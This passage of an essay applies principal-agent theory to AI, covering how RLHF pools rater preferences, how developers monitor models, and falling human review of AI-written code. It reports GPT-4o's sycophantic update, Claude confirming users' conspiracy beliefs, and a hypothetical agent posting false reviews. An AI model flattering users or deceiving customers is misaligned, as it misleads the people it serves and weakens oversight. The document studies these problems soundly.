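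Agents may also become too cautious. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, warns that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. A police officer who avoids every risky stop will attract fewer complaints, but may not do all that residents want from the police.

Close inspection is not always the best way to get more work out of someone. Alexander (2026) models an administration that decides whether to keep or dismiss an official. When the two share political views, the administration can encourage greater effort by judging the official only by whether projects succeed.

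The threat of removal can also lead officials to pander to the public, as Maskin and Tirole pointed out. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models legislators who each have private evidence about which policy would work best and who discuss it behind closed doors. A legislator may misrepresent that evidence to win colleagues over to the popular choice. This temptation weakens as more legislators share the decision, because each gets less of the credit for the result. Sharing responsibility can thus make agents more honest, even though it makes principals neglect monitoring.

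The effect depends on the discussion staying private, so greater openness could undo it. Critics have a similar worry about a House committee's proposal to put all committee votes in a public database. They fear that legislators would change their votes if constituents watched them closely, and so become more partisan. Ryan expects only limited effects, since members already vote in committee much as they do on the floor.

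## How AI training combines the preferences of many people

A single AI model may serve people in nearly every country, while a legislator answers to one district. Before releasing the model, the developer has to combine many people's preferences into one training target. If that target is wrong, the model will depart from its principals' wishes even though it gains nothing by doing so. The baseline formula d = g/(p·k) does not cover this case because it assumes the agent has something to gain.

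### Who can influence a model

At least four groups have a claim to be principals of an AI model, and they have very different means of influencing it.

| Principal | Main ways to influence the model |
|---|---|
| Developer | Chooses the training data, the raters and the rules; can retrain the model or withdraw it |
| Operator | Writes standing instructions for its own service; can switch to another developer's model |
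| User | Makes requests and sometimes rates answers; can stop using the service |
| Affected public | Can complain, sue or press for regulation, but cannot instruct the model |

The developer, operator and user can give an AI conflicting instructions, which is a case of common agency. Unlike two congressional committees, these principals are ranked. The developer's rules usually override the operator's, and the operator's usually override the user's. Users are by far the most numerous and individually have the least power.

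Whether the affected public belongs in the table depends on the definition of a principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economic theory of agency and the common law to AI systems that carry out tasks for people. It cites a legal definition that requires the agent to act under the principal's control, which would exclude the public, as it excluded the tenants in the roofer example.

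In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes a system's "shareholders", who build, sell, regulate or use it, from its "stakeholders", whom it affects. He expects the most serious failures where these are different people. One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will happen. Such software often learns from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been as well as where crimes took place. It therefore sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, and the arrests those officers make seem to confirm the prediction. A police department can stop using the software, but the residents of those neighbourhoods have little chance to correct it.

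### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a model to predict large amounts of text and then adjusting its behaviour with RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the typical procedure:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer pools the choices of many raters.
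3. The developer uses the pooled choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. The fitting process looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most likely.
4. The developer trains the AI model to give answers with high scores, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is

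1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is 1 point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is 3 points ahead wins 95 per cent.

If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores would be the same if a single unsure rater chose A 60 times out of 100, or if 60 raters strongly disliked B and the other 40 strongly disliked A. The formula suits one person who is sometimes unsure, but developers apply it to groups of people who disagree. Gölz and colleagues call the result a "mythical user", whose preferences best explain everyone's choices but may not match those of any real person.

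### When the minority cares more

Suppose 60 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 3. If people always choose the answer they value more, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score. RLHF therefore trains the model to give A, even though B's average value (0.4 × 3 = 1.2) is twice A's (0.6).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most students a little time, but some poorer students never find out how they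 could afford college.

The chatbot has done nothing wrong by the standard of congruence, which depends only on what the majority wants, but it has by the standard of average value, which takes account of how strongly people feel. Using average value requires someone to decide that one person's 3 really is three times another person's 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Most researchers who study how RLHF combines preferences nevertheless use average value, partly because a developer that cannot satisfy everyone should at least do well on average.

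The number of people makes no difference to the loss in the example. If 6 people out of 10 prefer A, the average loss from choosing it is 0.6, and it is still 0.6 if 600 million out of a billion do. What matters is how many people belong to each group and how strongly they feel:

| Share who prefer A | Average value of A | Average value of B | Answer that RLHF favours | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
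| 40% | 0.4 | 1.8 | B | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 1.2 | A | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.9 | A | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | A | 0 |

A growing service can move up or down this table depending on who joins. If 60 per cent of its users prefer A at the start and most of those who join also prefer A, the loss shrinks and eventually disappears.

LaCroix is more pessimistic. His "scaling hypothesis" holds that a system becomes harder to align with people's values as it becomes more general, spreads to more settings and affects a more diverse public. He describes this as a claim about structure, not a theorem. He points out that the more people there are, the fewer specific preferences they all share. This is a good reason to expect preferences to spread more widely and leave more people dissatisfied, but it does not show that the model moves further from their collective preference.

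His contrasting example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has few direct stakeholders, but it also has a precisely defined task, so either could explain its success.

### What comparisons leave out

In the 60/40 example, adding raters makes the mistake more likely. A wins a majority 75 per cent of the time with 11 randomly chosen raters and 98 per cent of the time with 101.

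A more sophisticated method would not solve the problem either. Suppose the 40 per cent valued B at 1 instead of 3. The average value of B would then be 0.4, and A would be the better answer. But everyone would make the same choices as before, so a developer could not tell from the data which situation it faced. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that if people always choose what they value more, no method can reliably rank answers by average value from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

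They also found that RLHF instead ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over the other answers. With only two answers this is the same as majority rule, but a third can change the result. Suppose 55 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55 per cent of the time. B beats A 45 per cent of the time and always beats C, an average of 72.5 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, though it would have scored A higher than B if the developer had left C out. A developer can influence the result by choosing which answers the raters compare.

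RLHF ranks answers by average value in some cases, such as when people's differences act like independent random noise of the same kind on every answer. That might be roughly true of small differences in taste about wording. It is not true of differences over the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied real ratings from a public dataset. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

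| Data used to train the reward model | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, estimating a range of values | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary combined model produced a compromise that neither set of instructions called for. The method in the last row estimates how widely the value of each answer varies and scores the answer by the low end of that range, so an answer that some raters strongly object to scores poorly even if others like it. This cut the rate of harmful choices by almost half, with little loss of helpfulness. The method also lets the developer detect differing preferences in its data. However, the two groups of comparisons differed because the raters had different instructions, so the test does not show how well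 the method would handle people who disagree about politics or religion.

### Why hesitation helps

Raters sometimes choose the answer they value less. They do this occasionally when their preference is weak but almost never when it is strong, so the frequency of these mistakes indicates how strong the preference is.

Suppose each person in the 60/40 example follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own values in place of the scores. The majority, who prefer A by 1, choose it 73 per cent of the time, and the minority, who prefer B by 3, choose A 5 per cent of the time. A now wins 46 per cent of all comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores B higher.

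Gölz and colleagues studied how far this can help. They assume that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in values multiplied by a number, β. A higher β means that people choose more consistently. They measure loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any single policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method could achieve as little as half the best possible average value.

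| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can avoid | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column comes from their formula (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) and applies when each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers. The last column is the square of the third and applies when training doesn't limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

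An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. A fifth of people value answer A at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. If β is 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but a developer cannot tell from these comparisons which answer is A.

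Asking the same people more questions would help a developer identify A, because the people who choose A over one answer would also choose it over the rest. The developer may therefore learn more from asking the same person a second question than from asking someone new a first one.

In the full version of RLHF, which penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour, distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers that the model will hardly ever give. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but is inaccurate on the rarer comparison between answers the model can realistically give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when raters compare answers drawn from the original model. They also show that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, always keeps distortion down to the level in the third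 column. This method searches for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time.

None of these limits depends on the number of users. They describe what remains after unlimited comparisons. With fewer comparisons there is also some random error, which shrinks as more people take part. The limits are also worst cases, so a particular model may do much better.

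The same formula can mislead people choosing between models. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, has visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and combines the results with a single Bradley–Terry model. Gölz and colleagues show that the top-ranked model could be far less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it.

### Asking a sample how much they care

A developer could ask people to score each answer instead of choosing between two. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such scores by least squares, a standard statistical method, does recover average values.

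The developer could ask a random sample of people instead of everyone. As with opinion polls in a legislator's district, the sample's accuracy would hardly depend on the size of the population. In the 60/40 example, B is better than A by 0.6 on average. A sample of 100 people would usually give an estimate within about 0.38 of that difference, and a sample of 1,000 within about 0.12. If people's values were twice as spread out, the developer would need four times as many raters for the same accuracy.

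Small groups are harder to represent. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users will have only about 10 members in a random sample of 1,000. The developer can recruit more of them, but only if it knows that the group matters.

A large sample doesn't help if the raters' preferences differ from those of the people the model serves. The college chatbot's feedback came mostly from well-off customers, and collecting ten times as much of it would only have measured those customers' preferences more precisely. Raters may also reward flattery, in which case their scores won't match what they would want after careful thought.

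### Raters who exaggerate

Scoring gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences. In the 60/40 example, the majority could claim to value A at 3 instead of 1, which would raise A's average from 0.6 to 1.8 and put it above B's. If both groups gave their favourite answer the highest possible score and the other answer zero, the averages would reflect only how many people preferred each answer, and the developer would get the same result as under majority rule.

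Pooled comparisons can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the example with three answers, if the 55 per cent who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average share of wins would fall from 72.5 to 45 per cent, and A would win with 55 per cent.

When a developer averages the scores of thousands of raters, each rater has little influence on the result. On a scale from 0 to 10, one rater out of 1,000 can move the average by at most 0.01. As with voters, having so little influence discourages effort, and here it also discourages lying. An organised group of raters is a greater danger, and some other ways of combining preferences give individuals much more power.

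Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined a method designed for raters with diverse preferences. They found a case in which one dishonest rater, who disagreed with all the others, could ruin the result for everyone by greatly exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including that rater, really cared about.

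A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with n raters achieves at most 1/n of the best possible average value, or a tenth with ten raters.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. It implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two answers. Suppose the method follows one rater out of a thousand. That rater values A at 1 and B at just under 1, while the other 999 value A at 0 and B at 1. The method chooses A, which the raters value at 0.001 on average, although they value B at almost 1 on average.

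This is the clearest case among these results of a loss that grows with the number of people. But those people are raters, and a developer can keep the same 100 raters while its users grow from a million to a billion. The developer can also accept some risk that raters will lie in exchange for a much better result when they are honest.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose such a compromise. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median preference for each feature of the answers, because exaggeration moves a median much less than an average. A rater can then gain only a little by lying, provided the model can adjust each feature independently of the others.

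Adding raters has two opposite effects on this method's guaranteed accuracy. If n raters each make c comparisons, one part of the upper limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while another grows in proportion to n/√c. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first part, but each rater must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. The actual error can be below this limit, so it doesn't necessarily rise when raters are added.

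### Do users have to agree with one another?

A different argument holds that large numbers make alignment impractical because of the communication it requires. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree on M tasks. For each task, they exchange messages until every pair's estimates of a certain quantity are very likely to lie within ε of each other. Nayebi argues that some sets of tasks require a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

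M·N²·log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of tasks doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The N² appears because N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

In the example behind the proof, each agent knows one number, and all the agents must agree on a quantity proportional to the sum. Nayebi shows that any two of them need about log(1/ε) bits to agree, then adds this up over all pairs. But one message can help many pairs agree. If 999 agents send their numbers to the thousandth, who adds them up and sends back the total, everyone agrees after 1,998 messages. With ε at 0.001, that takes roughly 40,000 bits, while adding up the pairs gives about 5 million. A cost proportional to N² therefore looks too high for this example, and one roughly proportional to N seems more plausible.

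The bound also has little bearing on people who want different things, because Nayebi's agents all try to estimate the same quantity and differ only in what they know and believe. Two users who disagree about whether a chatbot should swear could still disagree after sharing everything they know.

Most users of an AI model never need to agree with one another. Someone who wants a vegetarian recipe and someone who wants help with a tax form each need the model to understand their own request. More users therefore means more conversations, but the effort per user stays the same.

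When users do share a rule, they need a procedure for choosing it, such as a vote or a survey, but they don't need to agree unanimously. The flat owners could hire a surveyor by majority vote even if some never accepted that the roof needed inspecting. Nayebi's result is most relevant to a small group that has to reach a common understanding, such as several engineers and AI systems running a power station together.

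### Different answers for different people

A chatbot can give each user a different answer, unlike the roofer, who can build only one roof for the three owners. In the 60/40 example, giving A to the people who prefer it and B to the rest produces an average value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 1.2 for the best single answer. Personalisation removes the loss caused by the spread of preferences because the agent serves each principal separately.

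Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use information about a user, such as custom settings or earlier conversations, to place the user in one or more groups. The groups can overlap, which makes the problem harder. A user might be a nurse, a parent and a Spanish speaker, and each group might prefer a different answer. Training a separate model for every combination would be impractical, since 20 groups can form about a million combinations.

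One method keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group and combines the mixtures that apply to a given user. It needs only one comparison per person. The total number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so it rises slowly as the developer adds groups. It is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, because a random sample contains few members of a small group.

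A larger population therefore makes it easier for a service to learn what even quite unusual people want. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users has 100 members in a service with 10,000 users, but 10 million in a service with a billion.

For each group, the method eventually guarantees the same limit on distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is free to give it, distortion approaches 1 and the group loses almost nothing. If the information about users reveals nothing about their preferences, the worst case is no better than without personalisation.

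Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person and used held-back ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 with Nash learning, which treats everyone alike, and 1.08 with their method. This means their method gave that group 93 per cent of what the best single mixture of coffees could have given it, up from 78 per cent. The method also did better in an exploratory test with six answers to one question, but a language model had generated those ratings.

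Coffee is an easy case because nobody minds what other people drink. Kolt imagines a harder one, in which a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The agent might reach that goal by misleading customers or posting false reviews of rival products. Kolt asks what implicit limits apply to the agent and who is liable for any harm.

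Fitting the agent more closely to its user's wishes does not answer those questions. Suppose a tactic benefits the user by 1 and harms each of ten other people by 0.3. An agent that adopts it has not departed from its user's wishes, but the eleven people together are worse off by 2.

Developers therefore need some rules that apply to everyone. For example, a developer might have to decide how much a model may reveal about picking locks. The developer usually cannot tell a locksmith from a burglar, so both get the same answer. Some users will find the rule too strict and others too lax, even if the developer sets it at the average of what users prefer.

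## Monitoring an AI system with a billion users

After a developer writes a rule about locks, someone has to check that the model follows it, and many people depend on that check. OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and The Information wrote in July 2026 that the number was close to a billion. That is about thirty times as many people as California's senators represented in the 1990s.

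### How many conversations to read

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in a fraction f of its conversations, and someone reads a random sample of n of them. Each conversation has a chance of 1 − f of being free of the fault, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − f)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, the reader must bring this down to 0.05. That takes

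n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

conversations, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. As with the inspectors' sample of files, the total number of conversations does not matter.

| Frequency of the fault | Sample needed | Cases in a million conversations | Cases in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
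| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | probably none | 100 |

Reading 300,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 10,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs $500,000, or 50 cents per user for a service with a million users and 0.05 cents per user for one with a billion.

Software can do most of the reading, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000, a sample of 300,000 will produce about 300 false alarms and contain about three real cases of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If the software also misses half of the real cases, the sample has to double to catch the same number.

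The frequency of a rare fault is easier to estimate in a larger service, because there are more cases to find. Estimating it to within about 20 per cent takes around 100 cases. If the fault affects 1 in 100,000 conversations, finding that many means reading about 10 million. A service with only a million conversations would have about ten cases, too few for this estimate.

Some faults affect only certain users. Suppose the model gives the dangerous advice only in a language that accounts for 1 per cent of conversations, and in 1 of every 100,000 conversations in that language. A random sample of all conversations has to be 100 times as large, or 30 million. In general, if the affected group accounts for a share s of conversations, the sample has to be 1/s times as large. A developer who suspects the fault occurs in that language can read 300,000 conversations in it instead, but one with no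 such suspicion has to check every group. A service that grows from ten million users to a billion therefore needs no extra checking if the new users resemble the existing ones, but much more if they bring new languages and kinds of request.

The calculation changes if people care about the number of victims rather than the rate. Suppose a regulator will accept at most 100 cases of dangerous advice a week. For a service with a million conversations a week, that limit is 1 in 10,000, and the developer can check compliance by reading 30,000 conversations. For a service with a billion, the limit is 1 in 10 million, and the check takes 30 million conversations. Monitoring then grows in proportion to the service, though the cost per user stays the same.

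### When users reward the fault

All this assumes that the reader recognises the fault. OpenAI had enough data in April 2025, but still released a faulty update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as adapting answers to the quirks of the people who judge them, which makes the answers look better without improving them.

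The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights could do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 in user ratings, and a flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 in user ratings. The frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9 if user ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if they count for 40 per cent.

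Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users had responded well. As with the college chatbot, more feedback of the same kind would not have helped.

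OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was able to reverse its decision within days, while voters who regret electing a member of the US House usually have to wait two years.

An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. That is true, but differences in users' preferences do not explain the flattery. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the update departed from what the developer wanted, and probably from what most users would have wanted on reflection.

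Nothing in either account suggests that the number of users caused the problem. Thumbs-up ratings from 5,000 people would have had the same bias. But the company that made the mistake wrote both accounts within days and described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish the ratings or the weights.

### How often conversations go wrong

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a wider set of problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They asked whether a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Because they could seldom see what users did afterwards, they mainly measured the potential for such harm, which they call disempowerment.

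The conversations came from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded the plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action that clashed with their values | 0.018% |
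| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies or relatives were conspiring against them. In others, people sent romantic messages Claude had written and later said they regretted it.

By the sampling rule, someone would need to read about 4,000 random conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a severe distortion of beliefs. The risk varies greatly by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software made up around 40 per cent of all conversations, so a monitor studying disempowerment would do better to start with those about relationships.

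The ratings are rough. In a test, the more capable model's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but one level separates "moderate" from "severe". The first model also missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they said they regretted it. Users therefore seem able to report harm when they notice it, but may rate a harmful conversation highly when they don't.

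This supports OpenAI's explanation of the flattery, but people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model on 360 invented prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. A reward model therefore need not share the users' bias, though this one did not correct for it.

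How much of this is drift is also debatable. When a man asks Claude to agree that his partner is a narcissist and Claude agrees, he gets what he asked for. Sharma and colleagues judge the answer by his deeper values, which they cannot observe directly. Political scientists face the same difficulty when they try to measure voters' true interests.

### Who looks for faults

In a very large service, it may not matter much if users free-ride on each other's fault reports, as one would expect them to. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000 and 1 per cent of affected users report it, and the developer needs three days after the first report to correct it.

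| | A million conversations a day | A billion conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average wait for the first report | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| Average number of cases by then | 100 | 100 |
| Further cases during the correction | 30 | 30,000 |

The developer of a service with a billion users learns of a fault much sooner than the developer of one with a million, though after the same number of people have suffered from it. Free-riding would have to cut the reporting rate a thousandfold to cancel this advantage. But the fault does far more damage in the larger service while the developer works on the correction, so a fast response matters more as the number of users grows. When users like the fault, as they did with GPT-4o, the first complaint may take much longer to arrive.

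The developer can check the system without waiting for complaints, and it has more reason to do so than a flat owner or a voter because it has a large stake of its own, which grows with the number of users. Suppose a fault drives away one user in 1,000, and each lost user costs the developer $100. With a million users the developer loses $100,000, too little to justify the $500,000 check described above, but with a billion it loses $100 million. More principals can therefore mean more monitoring, because one party collects a payment from each of them and stands to lose it.

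A developer that monitors its own system has the same weakness as a large shareholder who monitors a company, in that it may want something different from the others. It has good reason to look for faults that drive customers away, but less reason to look for faults that keep customers talking. It has even less reason to look for harm to people who are not its customers, such as the target of a message that Claude helped someone write.

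Outsiders cannot easily make up for this, because they cannot see other people's conversations. The accounts of the GPT-4o episode and the figures on disempowerment depend on data that only the developer held. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the rating models so that other companies could repeat the analysis, but each company can choose whether to repeat it.

### One model, many copies

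Copies of an AI model tend to make the same mistake, whereas when one legislator misjudges a law, hundreds of others may not. Suppose 100 roofers each have a 10 per cent chance of being careless. If they learned the trade separately, about ten of them will be careless. If they are copies of one roofer, there is a 90 per cent chance that none is careless and a 10 per cent chance that all of them are. The expected number of bad roofs is the same in both cases, but with copies nearly all the risk is of many roofs being bad at once.

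Copies of an AI model take much less work to check than separate agents, however. An inspector has to visit all 100 roofers to assess their work, but one who finds a fault in one copy of a model has learned something about all the others. A developer can also ask a model the same question a thousand times before releasing it, which nobody can do with a candidate for office. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it corrected the fault for everyone at once.

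Two copies will still behave differently if they have received different instructions or remember different conversations. OpenAI found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse. A tester who started every conversation without stored memories would have missed this. Personalisation reduces the loss from preference spread, but it makes monitoring harder because a monitor learns less about one person's chatbot by checking another's.

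### The time of the people who check

A member of the US House has about five seconds a year for a private meeting with each constituent. A chatbot has no such limit, because the developer can run more copies on more computers. Adding users therefore doesn't weaken personal contact in the way that adding constituents does. But a user who objects to flattery can change it only in their own conversations, because only the developer can change the default for everyone.

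The people who check the model's work have limited attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. By default, it asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

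Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still monitor Claude, but now do so by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and neither figure measures how many wrong actions they catch.

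Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. It found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, so people tended to check less where the work was harder to judge. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. An AI model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

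Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions. Free-riding can't explain this drop in monitoring, because each session usually has one principal, regardless of the user's experience. Experienced users may trust the tool more or find the approval requests tedious.

### A firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

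The company reached its target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as the work of AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
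| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. If this rise and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting period, the number of unreviewed changes increased about ninefold.

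He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the weeks after an AI-written change. These measures would not detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain. They also depend on somebody noticing a fault. If people read less of the code, a steady rate of reversals could mean that quality is steady, or that there are more faults and people notice a smaller share of them.

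The company had unusually good conditions for using AI, so the results may not apply to other firms. Its developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The case is still useful for studying the number of principals, because the engineers all worked for one employer. There was more to monitor because the agents did more work. Chatbot users also add to the work that could be checked, but a developer looking for common faults can check a sample. A company can't rely on a sample if any one bad change might bring down its service.

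Automated review helps only as far as the reviewing software can be trusted. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook its own mistakes. He et al. did not measure how many faults the automated reviews caught.

Evidence from public software projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 per cent before AI agents were in use, and it then fell below 30 per cent.

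*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. About two thirds of these came from people who did not own the code, and their contributions went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. If reviewers concentrated on the riskiest work, we would expect contributions from non-owners to receive more scrutiny. But non-owners may have used AI mainly for small, obvious corrections, and the study leaves the types of task for later research.

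### Who pays for a fault

In the baseline formula d = g/(p·k), the threat of losing k limits how far the agent departs from its principals' wishes. Retraining a model is more a repair than a threat, because it removes the fault whether or not the model had reason to fear retraining. The developer bears the loss, through lost customers, court cases and the cost of fixing the model.

Users can punish a chatbot's developer by leaving, and unlike voters they do not have to organise a majority. Losing 1 per cent of voters affects a legislator only in a close race, but a developer with a billion users loses ten million of them if 1 per cent leave. That is the same fraction of its business as it would lose if 1 per cent of a million users left, so this sanction does not weaken as the number of users grows. However, users will leave only if they notice the fault, dislike it and have a better alternative.

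People who never chose the service cannot punish it by leaving, so they have to rely on the law. A court can hold a developer liable no matter how many users it has, just as Brazilian courts can convict the mayor of a village or a city. But a fine that would ruin a small company may be a minor expense for one with a billion users, so legal sanctions must grow with the size of the business or the harm to deter large developers.

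### Does the theory fit AI at all?

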